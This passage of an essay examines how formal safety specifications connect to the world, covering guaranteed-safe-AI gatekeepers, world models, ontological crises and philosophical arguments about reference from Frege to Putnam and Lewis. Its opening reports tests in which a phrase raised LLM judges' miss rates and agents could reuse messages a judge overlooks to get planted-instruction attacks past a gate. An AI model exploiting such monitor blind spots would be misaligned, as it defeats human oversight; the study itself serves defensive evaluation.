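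The phrase clearly raised the miss rates of eight of the eleven judges that Ray tested this way. The two Claude models missed fewer violations with the phrase present, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. None of the eleven is a current frontier model, so today's judges may do better. This attack can't affect the payment cap, because checking the cap doesn't involve the judge.

Misses are often correlated. If a judge overlooks a kind of message every time, sending ten copies is no more likely to get one through than sending one. But an agent that finds such a message can use it indefinitely.

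The formula also doesn't cover how the agent reacts to being blocked. One agent might give up while another tries a different violation, and their records without a gate may look the same. Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. A strict gate cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a repeat of 389 of these tasks, the gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it.

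### Why perception is hard to specify

The obvious remedy, specifying and verifying the labelling function too, is difficult. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues explain why with the example of a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. A specification of the detector would have to define, in terms of pixels, what counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. Nobody knows how to write such a definition, whether the detector is a neural network or an ordinary program.

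Developers usually supply labelled pictures instead, but these are a finite set of examples, while a formal specification covers every input. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are 256^1,800,000 possible pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* endorses a suggestion by Seshia and colleagues to specify the whole system's behaviour instead. The car's rule is to keep a minimum distance from any object. Engineers can then work out which detection errors would break that rule, and look for those. If the detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but the car brakes in time, the error doesn't matter. This works well in a simulation, where the program has the position of every object. To apply the results to the road, the engineers still have to argue that the simulated camera fails in the same situations as the real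 one.

Another proposal is to put the neural network into the specification. In the rule

∀x (Person(x) ∧ Near(x) → Slow),

Person(x) can mean that a trained network's output for object x is above 0.5. This gives the symbol a precise definition that nobody had to write by hand. If the network uses only additions, multiplications by constants and choices between linear pieces, as many do, the theory of the real numbers can express that definition, so questions about the rule remain decidable in principle. In practice, networks with billions of parameters are far too large for today's verifiers. Computers also round their arithmetic, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the network that runs.

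The larger problem is that the rule now concerns the network's output. If the network fails to recognise someone carrying a large box, the cart may speed past that person without breaking the rule. A system that searches hard for fast routes might even favour places where the network makes such mistakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* relates this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

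### The Guaranteed Safe AI architecture

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors wrote that paper in 2024 to describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which describes which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

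The world model is necessary because most safety rules are about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can show that the cart's program outputs "slow" when it receives the signal "seen", but not that the cart will stop before it hits anyone.

The paper ranks ways of producing each component by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded. For world models, the lowest level is having no model. The levels then rise through black-box simulators and models audited by experts to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest level again has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The table gives the levels for specifications, with examples for the cart.

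| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The cart just drives |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Supervisors watch it and say whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | "Be careful around people" |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | v² ≤ 2ad |
| 4 | Formal rules whose basic terms are neural networks | The slow-down rule, with a network deciding who is a person |
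| 5 | Formal rules built from parts that AI writes and people audit | An AI-written definition of "near" that engineers have checked |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full definition of injuring someone |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | No example exists |

The ranking concerns the text of the specification, so a higher level doesn't guarantee better measurements. The braking rule at level 3 still needs a sensor to supply d.

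A guarantee is also only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the cart takes ten steps a second, and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each one. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps, so the proof guarantees only about a 75% chance that the rule holds for the whole shift. The true probability may be much higher, since most model errors won't cause a violation.

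### Whether the gap to reality defeats the approach

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that there are gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. On this view, anyone who proves a property relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

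Andrew Dickson, another critic, cites the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures inside the program, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson adds that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular physical machine matches the one described, since it could have a faulty part or a hidden modification.

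Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees supports a guarantee if the temperature does stay below 50, however much it varies. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can happen, and probably much that can't.

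We can apply this to the braking rule v² ≤ 2ad. Suppose the sensor may overstate the distance by up to e metres, and people walk towards the cart at up to p metres per second. The cart takes v/a seconds to stop, during which a person can cover pv/a metres. If m is the measured distance, the cart will have stopped before they meet whenever

v² + 2pv ≤ 2a(m − e).

For v = 2 and a = 1, the original rule required 2 metres. With e = 0.3 and p = 1.5, the new rule requires 5.3 metres. The new rule is still a sentence about real numbers that a program can decide, and it doesn't require predicting what a particular person will do.

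This reply is convincing for measured quantities with known limits, but a cautious model can be too restrictive. If the model also includes the possibility of people stepping out from behind any shelf, no speed above zero is safe beside the shelves. Seshia and colleagues noticed the same problem with cars. A model that includes everything other drivers could physically do will nearly always include an accident, so the verifier rejects every design. They suggest using probabilities where there is enough data to estimate them, and cautious limits elsewhere.

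Ammann also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over. It is then enough to verify that the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover, which may mean looking just a few steps ahead. The cart's backup could simply brake. But a monitor that relies on the same camera as the main controller won't detect a person the camera missed.

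Steve Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify the world as they find it. He and Tegmark had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of permitted sequences, and the machine would only need a proof that it can't make anything else.

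That is a much more practical goal. The warehouse equivalent is to let the cart go fast only in listed aisles with locked doors. But the proof then shows only that the machine follows the list. The people who made the list still have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless or the locked aisles are empty.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several. They still disagree about whether enough of the danger from advanced AI lies in areas that can be modelled. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but the most powerful AI systems to argue that it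 is needed. This complaint seems fair to me for some of the broader claims, but not for Ammann's narrower ones.

### Blocking whatever any plausible reading forbids

Designers may also be unsure what their own specification means. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose blocking an action if it would violate even one plausible reading of it.

Suppose a cart is instructed to slow down "near people", and an AI system assigns a probability of 50% to the reading "within 1 metre", 45% to "within 2 metres" and 5% to "in the same aisle". The proposed action is to drive fast with someone 3 metres away in the cart's aisle. Only the third reading forbids this, so the probability of a violation is 5%, and a gate with a 10% limit would allow it. Under the cautious rule, the gate would block the action if a reading with 5% probability counts as plausible.

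*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) develops a related method for handling uncertainty about the world. The method looks for a hypothesis that fits the evidence reasonably well and predicts a high risk of harm, then uses that prediction as a cautious estimate of the risk.

If the readings are formal rules, blocking whatever any of them forbids is the same as enforcing all of them together. In a decidable language, a program can check whether the cart can obey them all. The cart always can if the readings only prohibit things and staying still violates none of them. But if one reading requires the cart to leave a bay when a person approaches and another requires it to stay still, no action satisfies both.

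The rule has two other weaknesses. Someone has to decide how improbable a reading must be before the gate ignores it, and if the threshold is too low, the cart may hardly be able to move. The intended reading also has to be among the candidates. If the designers meant to include people on the other side of a curtain and none of the three readings includes them, the cautious rule doesn't protect those people.

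### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to build the Guaranteed Safe AI architecture. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that frontier AI could control systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

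ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to train special AI models, and moved the £18 million set aside for it into software tools for modelling and verification. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to train special ones. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

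Ammann concedes in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software for critical systems. A call for teams to build or attack such software closed on 1 July, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The programme has moved to cybersecurity, where terms are easier to tie to the world. For example, whether a firewall forwarded a packet is a fact about bits, which a program can read without a camera or a judge. The programme still has harder cases to address. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to check specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that find hidden assumptions and counterexamples for them. The thesis also calls for further work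 on Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about this system and not another.

### When the system changes its world model

In the Guaranteed Safe AI architecture, the specification is written in terms of the world model. An AI system that learns may replace that model with a better one, and the old terms may then have no counterpart in the new model.

Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states or objects that a model contains. De Blanc proposes looking for a translation between the old states and the new ones. Ideally, the system gets the same prediction whether it translates a state before or after predicting the result of an action. When no translation is perfect, the system uses the one with the smallest mismatch between the two predictions, and values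 each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

Suppose the cart's first model had only two states for a person, "near" and "far", and its new model records distances in centimetres. The best translation might match 220 centimetres to "near" with a probability of 60%. The designers meant to prohibit going fast near a person by giving it a penalty of 10, but at 220 centimetres the penalty becomes 6, which the cart might accept to save time.

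The translation also can't distinguish things that the models represent in the same way. If a person standing still and a shop-window dummy produce the same sensor readings and block the cart in the same way, the quality of the match gives no basis for mapping "person" to one rather than the other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the general problem ontology identification. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares, then at MIRI, describes a system whose goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers give it a way to find the atoms in its model. The system then develops a model based on protons, neutrons and electrons, in which atoms are no longer basic objects. It may find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely. Its behaviour would then depend on any tiny probability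 it still gives to worlds in which atoms are basic.

A prohibition fails differently. Suppose the cart's first model contains a list of tracked objects, some of which satisfy Person(x). An update replaces the list with a model that predicts camera images directly and has no separate objects. Nothing in the new model satisfies Person(x), so the slow-down rule is vacuously true, and the cart may go at any speed. The rule failed in the same way when the tracking system recorded weights in grams, but here nobody has made a mistake in the specification.

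The designers can keep the old detector running alongside the new model, so that "person" keeps its old connection to the camera, but the old detector's errors would remain too. They can also store recordings of someone near the cart and reject any new model in which the rule doesn't apply to those scenes. This check would catch the missing list of objects, but not a model that recognises everyone in the recordings yet fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

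## Arguments over whether a formal text can fix what its words refer to

Cameras, wires and stored recordings connect the word "person" to people from outside the specification. Designers might hope to make that connection within the specification instead, by adding axioms until only people fit the word. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether this is possible. The mathematics they rely on is simple and mostly consists of relabelling the objects in a domain. They disagree about what, besides the sentences we accept, gives a word its reference.

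### Hilbert and Frege

In 1899 David Hilbert published axioms for geometry without first explaining what points and lines are. He held that the axioms define those words. Gottlob Frege objected in letters that this confused definitions, which give words their meanings, with axioms, which state truths. He argued that people have to know what "point" means before they can tell whether an axiom about points is true, and complained that Hilbert's axioms didn't let him decide whether his pocket watch was a point.

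Hilbert thought this freedom was an advantage. If someone uses "point" for something else (his examples were love, law and chimney sweeps) and the axioms hold of those things, then Pythagoras's theorem holds of them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) explains that Frege and Hilbert also disagreed about how to prove that axioms are consistent and independent of one another. Hilbert's method requires words whose meanings can change. To show that one axiom doesn't follow from the rest, he reinterpreted the words so that the rest were true and that one was false.

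Frege compared such axioms to equations with several unknowns, which may have one solution, many or none. On his account, Hilbert's axioms define a condition that whole systems of objects and relations can meet, and they don't define "point". The bay axioms, for example, define a condition that two loading bays and a pair of gloves both meet. Logicians today use Hilbert's method, but they describe what the axioms define much as Frege did.

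Hilbert thought geometry came from more than the axioms. Tan notes in *The Origins of the Frege-Hilbert Controversy in the Foundations of Geometry* that Hilbert mentions our intuition of space as a ground for geometry. Rohr (2023) traces the whole disagreement between Frege and Hilbert to different notions of intuition and of its relation to axioms in *The Frege–Hilbert controversy in context*.

### Newman's objection to Russell

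Bertrand Russell applied a similar idea to the physical world in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that when we hear notes of different pitches, the stimuli reaching our ears must form a series that matches the notes, but we can't know what the stimuli are like in themselves. In general, he thought, we can know only the structure of the unperceived world.

The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which explains "structure" with the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though it contains only dots and lines.

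Suppose we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure. Any collection with the right number of things has such a relation. For example, four strangers have the structure of a square if we assign each one to a corner and let R relate two of them whenever a side joins their corners. R exists because Russell's own logic counts any set of pairs as a relation. We therefore learn nothing important from Russell's claim except how many things there are.

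The same thing happens to a specification whose symbols have no meaning apart from the axioms. It amounts to the statement that there are two things, a and b, and two properties, Cart and Other, for which the bay axioms hold. Any two things whatever make this true. (Philosophers call such a statement a Ramsey sentence.)

Newman considers two ways Russell could answer his objection. In one, Russell admits only "real" relations and excludes mere lists of pairs. But real relations are easy to find once the things have names. Suppose there are four events, and the required structure links one of them to each of the other three. Call that event *a* and the others α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then links exactly the right pairs, and it isn't a mere list.

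Russell could instead admit only "important" relations. But we know nothing about these relations except which things they link, so we have no basis for ranking them. Importance would have to be a basic feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as one event being next to another in space and time.

Russell admitted in a letter of April 1928 that he should have noticed the problem himself. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a "not", which affects how we should read Russell's view of the problem.

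The cart's designers may need to fix the meaning of more than one word. Suppose a laser rangefinder settles what "near" means, but nothing settles what "slow" means. The rule ∀t (Near(t) → Slow(t)) is still trivial, because "slow" could stand for a property that every moment has. The rule restricts the cart only if something other than the rule fixes what both words mean.

### Quine's proxy functions

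The American philosopher W. V. Quine approached the problem by considering how people learn a language. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he defines a proxy function as an explicit rule that matches objects one to one with other objects. In one of his examples, the proxy of a body is the rest of the universe. "Tabitha" then stands for everything except a certain cat, and "is a cat" is true of anything that is the universe minus a cat. "Tabitha is a cat" is still true, because this is the relabelling construction with a rule we can write down.

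Quine adds the premise that experience bears on whole sentences rather than single words. We learn to say "There's a rabbit" in certain situations, and we learn which sentences follow from which. A proxy function changes none of this, so no evidence favours the view that we are talking about rabbits rather than their proxies. Quine thought switching to proxies would be gratuitous, and wanted to establish only that it was possible.

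Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, argues that the proxies fail Quine's own test. If f sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London, a translator who uses f has to render "London is foggy" as something like "f(London) is the proxy of a foggy thing". Someone standing in London fog who has come to believe that Everest doesn't exist would accept the original sentence but reject the translation, so the two don't go with the same experiences. Using numbers as proxies would make such doubts less likely, but would support only the much weaker conclusion that "London" refers either to London or to something whose existence nobody could have good reason to doubt.

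A defender of Quine can reply that the speaker never utters the translation. The speaker's sentence is "London is foggy" on either interpretation, and f appears only in the translator's account of it. Reynolds answers that Quine would then need evidence about words that is separate from evidence about sentences, which Quine's premise rules out. This seems to be a real problem for Quine's argument for the conclusion, but it doesn't affect the relabelling construction.

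### Putnam's argument from unintended structures

Hilary Putnam put these ideas to work against a view he called metaphysical realism. On that view, even a theory that passes every possible test might be false, because the world may not be the way the theory describes it. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues as follows:

1. Only two things could settle what our words refer to: the theory we accept and the observations we make. The alternative is a mysterious power of the mind to grasp objects directly.
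2. Imagine an ideal theory, one that is consistent, agrees with every observation and is as reasonable to accept as any theory could be.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the theory is true in some structure.
4. That structure may consist of numbers. But we can replace each element that stands for an observable thing with the thing itself, so that words such as "red" and "touches" apply to the right things.
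5. The resulting structure fits both the theory and the observations. By the first premise, nothing could disqualify it as an intended interpretation.

The ideal theory is therefore true, and the realist's claim that it might be false makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* gives a version whose domain consists entirely of things in the world. It uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems to find a structure with as many elements as the world has objects, then pairs each element with a different object.

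The conclusion is strange when applied to a floor. Suppose nobody ever loads or inspects the floor of the north bay, and the best theory, based on similar floors, includes the sentence "this floor is sound". A realist would say the floor may still be weak. Putnam argues that some interpretation of "sound" makes the theory true and fits everything anyone will ever observe, and that nothing makes that interpretation wrong. He rejects the reply that the floor would break if someone loaded it, because "would", he says, also gets its interpretation from our theory and observations.

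Putnam also applies the argument to mathematics. Gödel believed that some sets are not "constructible", meaning that we can't build them up by definable steps. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle whether he was right. For any countable list of real numbers, Putnam proves that some structure includes the whole list and satisfies both those axioms and the sentence "every set is constructible". This holds even if some numbers on the list are not constructible. The list could record every measurement anyone will ever make, so if only axioms and measurements fix what "set" means, nothing makes Gödel's belief true. The theorem needs stronger assumptions than Putnam suggests, because it implies that the axioms of set theory are consistent, which those axioms can't prove unless they are inconsistent.

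### Cats and cherries

Putnam's other argument needs only relabelling. Someone might object to Quine that a good interpretation must also get the truth values right in situations that haven't arisen. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam met this demand by letting the reference of a word depend on the situation:

| Situation | "Cat" stands for | "Mat" stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees |
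| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks |

Under the new interpretation, "A cat is on a mat" means that a cherry is on a tree in the first situation, where cats are on mats and cherries are on trees, so it is true. In the second situation it has its usual meaning and is true. In the third it means that a cherry is on a quark, which is false. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same situations as before, even though "cat" stands for cherries in the actual world, which is an example of the first situation.

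Putnam showed how to reinterpret the words of a language while keeping every sentence true in exactly the same situations. If reference depends only on which sentences are true in which situations, then nothing settles that "cat" refers to cats. As PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* points out, Putnam didn't accept this conclusion. He took it as a reason to reject metaphysical realism.

### Just more theory

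One reply is that something other than the theory fixes what its words refer to. For example, "cat" may refer to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answers that this explanation adds another sentence to our theory, which we can reinterpret along with the rest.

Suppose the cart's designers add the axiom Triggers(a, s), meaning that the bay named a is the one that triggers signal s. In fact, the north bay triggers it. If we swap the two bays throughout the interpretation, a names the south bay, but what "Triggers" refers to changes to match, so the axiom is still true. The axiom could rule out this interpretation only if "Triggers" already referred to triggering, but the designers wanted to know how any of their words could refer to anything.

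Putnam gives the same reply to every proposal to fix reference by adding more sentences. Even all the true sentences of the language would not fix what its words refer to, because the words can be reassigned to different objects in a way that keeps every one of those sentences true.

### What the theorems prove

David Lewis, who defended realism, thought Putnam's conclusion incredible and looked for the mistake in the argument. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) points out that the argument needs little mathematics. A consistent theory is true in some structure, and relabelling can carry that structure over to any collection with enough things in it, so nearly any world can satisfy nearly any theory. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating this.

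The theorems therefore show only that sentences don't determine an interpretation by themselves. The further claim that nothing else determines one comes from Putnam's first premise, which Lewis identifies with a theory of reference he calls global descriptivism.

Lewis accepts a local version of this theory. When a detective describes what Jack the Ripper did, the new name refers to whoever best fits the description. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. Global descriptivism applies the method to the whole vocabulary at once, so that every word refers to whatever makes the total theory true. Almost any consistent theory then comes out true, whether or not it is ideal. Lewis concludes that global descriptivism is false and that some further condition must limit what words can refer to, even if nobody has identified it yet.

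The theorems also assume that "and", "not" and "there is" keep their usual meanings in every structure. Lewis reports Robert Farrell's complaint that Putnam has no right to exempt these logical words, since the same doubts ought to apply to them.

Lewis's distinction between local and global descriptivism is useful for writing specifications. A comment beside a formula, such as "a is the bay beside the gate", is a local description, which works for any reader who knows what a gate is. Without the comments, the formulas are a case of global descriptivism, because each symbol has to get its reference from the others.

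### Satisfying a condition and stating it

Lewis replies that the "just more theory" move rests on confusing stating a condition with meeting it, a reply he credits to Michael Devitt among others. If words refer to whatever stands in a certain causal relation to them, an acceptable interpretation must assign each word what actually stands in that relation to it. It isn't enough for the sentence "words refer to what causes them" to be true under some reading of "causes".

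Because the axiom Triggers(a, s) is text, relabelling can change what it is about. But the current in a cable from a sensor in the north bay comes from there however anyone interprets the word "triggers".

Whenever someone describes the causal relation, Putnam can ask what fixes the meaning of that description. Lewis and Devitt admit that nobody can win this exchange, because every answer consists of more words, but failing to win it doesn't make the answer false. Lewis adds that the same objection would work equally well against the mysterious mental powers that Putnam exempts, since "directly grasps" needs an interpretation as much as "causes" does.

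Lewis thinks the move is partly right, in that reference can't be entirely up to us. If words referred to their causes only because we had decided they should, that decision would be one more thing we say or think, and Putnam could reinterpret it.

This strong reply helps the author of a specification more than any of the others, because an author can have a cable installed. But it doesn't settle which causal relation determines reference. The bay, the sensor, the cable and the electrician all helped to cause the signal. Putnam mentions a similar difficulty for Gareth Evans's view that a term refers to the main source of the beliefs we associate with it. Textbooks may well be the main source of most people's beliefs about electrons. Evans answered by restricting the kinds of causal chain that count. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* describes a more ambitious programme, due to Hartry Field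 and Jerry Fodor, to identify reference with a causal relation between words and objects and derive the meanings of sentences from it.

Putnam also raises the question for machines. Psychologists often picture the brain as a computer that works in an inner formal language. If understanding that language is only a matter of having a program for using it, and the program deals only with what is inside the computer, it is unclear how the inner words could refer to anything outside. Putnam grants that science can describe how the senses turn events in the environment into inner sentences, and he thinks this work is worth doing. But he denies that such a description explains how the whole system of sentences, including the description itself, comes to refer.

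### Properties that are easier to mean

Lewis proposes that the missing condition concerns the things we refer to. Drawing on a proposal by G. H. Merrill, he argues that some classes are more eligible than others to be what a word stands for. Electrons, for example, resemble one another in ways that don't depend on us. The coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe don't form a natural object, though he can refer to their sum if he tries.

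Eligibility comes in degrees. The most eligible properties are the basic ones of physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the longer it takes to define them in terms of the basic ones. Cats and pencils need long definitions, but Putnam's shifting mixture of cats and cherries needs a longer one. The correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with giving our words eligible referents. A theory can then be false, because the interpretations that would make it true may give its words referents that aren't eligible enough.

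This resembles the "importance" that Newman thought absurd as a basic ingredient of the world. Lewis accepts what the comparison implies, arguing that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special and that sounding medieval is no objection. But another of Newman's points still applies. Even if some relations are special, we need a reason to think they don't generate every structure we might ask for. Otherwise, some eligible interpretation would make almost any theory true.

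The measure of eligibility may also favor the wrong interpretation. Quine mentions a strengthened form of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem that lets us read any consistent theory with finitely many axioms as a theory about whole numbers. We can write each predicate's new meaning as an arithmetical formula whose length depends mainly on the length of the axioms. A definition of "cat" in terms of quarks would be vastly longer. If addition and multiplication count as natural, the most eligible interpretation of a theory about cats might therefore be about numbers. Williams (2005) argues that Lewis's proposal is well motivated but has severe limitations, and traces them to one element that future work should amend.

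Eligibility gives the cart's designers little help. It may rule out Quine's universe minus a cat as the referent of "cat", but nobody would confuse the two. It doesn't settle whether *a* names the north bay or the south bay, since the two are equally natural. Gloves are no less natural than bays. Two metres is no more natural a boundary for "near" than 2.1 metres. Designers also can't make a property more natural by writing about it. If Lewis is right, eligibility explains why their ordinary words aren't hopelessly ambiguous, but they still have to specify which bay they mean.

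### Use in a community

Putnam had earlier defended a more social account in *Meaning and reference* (1973), which argues that two people can be in exactly the same psychological state and still mean different things by the same word. On this account, what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and partly on other speakers. People who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they defer to others who can. Someone gives a thing a name, and later speakers intend to use the name as earlier ones did.

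*Models and Reality* points out that this explains how reference spreads but not how it starts. In a naming ceremony, people must already be able to single out the thing they are naming. Pointing at it doesn't help, because a gesture needs an interpretation too.

Conventions about whole sentences don't fix what the individual words refer to. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* gives the example of a community whose members say "la neige est blanche" only when they believe that snow is white. This convention pairs the sentence with the situations in which snow is white. Putnam's table of cats and cherries preserves such pairings while changing what the words refer to. A second step is therefore needed to select among the interpretations that fit the pairings, and Lewis's theory uses eligibility for this.

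These gaps rarely matter, however, for a label on a bay. When someone points at a bay, people in the warehouse take them to mean the bay, not everything in the universe except it. If the drivers, the dispatcher and the people who maintain the map all call the north bay "a", and correct anyone who doesn't, that practice gives the constant its reference. The constant has the same reference in a specification as long as those people read the specification and connect it to the equipment.

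The practice can also change while the text stays the same. If the crew repaints the letters by mistake, *a* still names the north bay for the people who know the warehouse, and they can say that the paint is wrong. But if nobody notices and the staff go by the new letters for ten years, then on this account *a* comes to name the south bay. The rule against taking heavy loads into *a* then no longer protects the weak floor, although nobody has edited the rule.

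### Whether anything needs fixing

Putnam's own response was to reject the question. He thought it was a mistake to imagine a language whose use we have completely described and then ask what interpretation it has. He wrote, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On his view, understanding a sentence means knowing how to verify it, which doesn't involve picking out a structure. We can then say that "cat" refers to cats, and that an interpretation on which it refers to dogs is unintended, because we don't mean dogs by "cat".

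Putnam argues that a metaphysical realist can't give that answer, because the realist must first explain what attaches the words "refers to cats" to the world. Putnam's own view makes some facts depend on our interests and decisions. He calls these facts "soft" and says he doesn't regret them, but Lewis does. Lewis regards the position as pretended realism, in which people talk exactly as realists do without meaning to describe a world that might differ from their best theory.

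Other philosophers accept the trivial answer without the theory of verification. On this deflationary view, "'cat' refers to cats" is all there is to say about the reference of "cat". In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen treats Putnam's argument as being about languages seen from the outside, with few constraints on what their words refer to. Speakers of a language aren't in that position, and they can't seriously wonder whether their own word "cat" refers to cherries, since they would have to use the word to ask.

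This answer works well for speakers, but it assumes that they understand their language. The author of a specification is a speaker only of the language used in its comments. The symbols Cart and a are new, and other people and machines will receive them from outside. Putnam's argument is strongest in that situation.

Putnam's emphasis on verification is closer to practical advice. The designers could supplement the formula with a way to check whether someone is near, such as measuring the distance with a tape measure. They would have to avoid defining "near" as the output of the cart's own detector, because then the detector could never be wrong. Putnam's version allows for such errors, since he describes understanding as a network of procedures that speakers share and revise. An engineer can use the tape measure to correct the detector, and can correct the tape measure too with a better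 instrument.

An engineer who reads a comment such as "a is the north bay" can go and look at the bay, but the control program runs in exactly the same way if someone deletes the comment.
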